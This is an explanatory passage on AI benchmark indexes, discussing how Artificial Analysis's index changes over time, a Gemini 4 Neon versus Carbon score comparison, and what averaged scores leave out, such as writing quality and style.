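By late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small* listed the same model at 10 on its "high" setting and 13 on its "reasoning" setting. Artificial Analysis' *Inkling* puts the larger model at 11 or 12, so which of the two is ahead depends on the setting. Both models' scores had fallen by a factor of three or four because Artificial Analysis had replaced much of the index with harder tests. By October, it no longer counted five evaluations that had made up 54% of the total in June.

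Replacing saturated components keeps the index useful for the best models, but, as with LiveBench, scores from different versions aren't comparable. Harder replacements can also make the index less useful for weaker models. At the "high" setting, Inkling Small scores 1.5% or less on three evaluations that carry 40% of the weight, so those tests can hardly separate it from a much worse model.

### Neon, Carbon and the hardest work

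Gemini 4 Neon scores 61 on the Artificial Analysis index and Gemini 4 Carbon scores 60, according to a table Google published on 18 November 2026. But in the same table, which Willison (2026) reproduced, Google recommends Carbon for the "hardest long-horizon projects and deep research". Willison also thought Carbon drew better pelicans, and Arena's voters ranked it slightly above Neon that month.

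The one-point gap is within the rough error calculated above, and rounding alone could make a gap of 0.1 look like 1, so this may not be a contradiction. Carbon may really be better at very long projects, which are only part of the index. Google also had a commercial reason to give its most expensive model the most impressive description. Willison's preference adds little evidence, because he had only one drawing per reasoning level and hadn't yet tried Neon's highest level.

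Artificial Analysis (2026) described Neon as slightly more intelligent than Carbon and about 17% cheaper per task. The saving probably matters more to most buyers than the gain in intelligence. Someone with a month-long research project would do better to try both models on part of it.

### What the average leaves out

An accurate average can hide large differences between a model's scores in different categories. Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, lists Mistral Large 4 at 26.0 overall, with 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general questions, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. An equally weighted average of only coding and knowledge work would be 29.8, and one of only coding and science would be 16.0.

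No set of weights is correct for everyone. Artificial Analysis now also combines its evaluations into indexes for particular professions. According to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, the finance and accounting index gives 30% of the weight to AA-Briefcase, twice its share in the main index, and 25% to business knowledge. Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for software engineering and maths. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates four abilities for each model instead of one, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for models.

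Weighting can't account for qualities that nobody has measured. The main Artificial Analysis index is in English and mostly text-based. None of its nine evaluations measures whether an explanation suits a beginner or whether a model is pleasant to work with, although the users in Itzhak and colleagues' survey named workflow and style as the main things that benchmarks miss. Artificial Analysis has begun to score some of these qualities, such as the use of filler, but doesn't include those scores in the index.

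Test designers have reason to prefer coding and physics, where a program or an answer key can determine whether a model succeeded. Good writing depends partly on the reader's taste, as Majumdar argues, so adding a writing test to an index would mean choosing whose taste to count.
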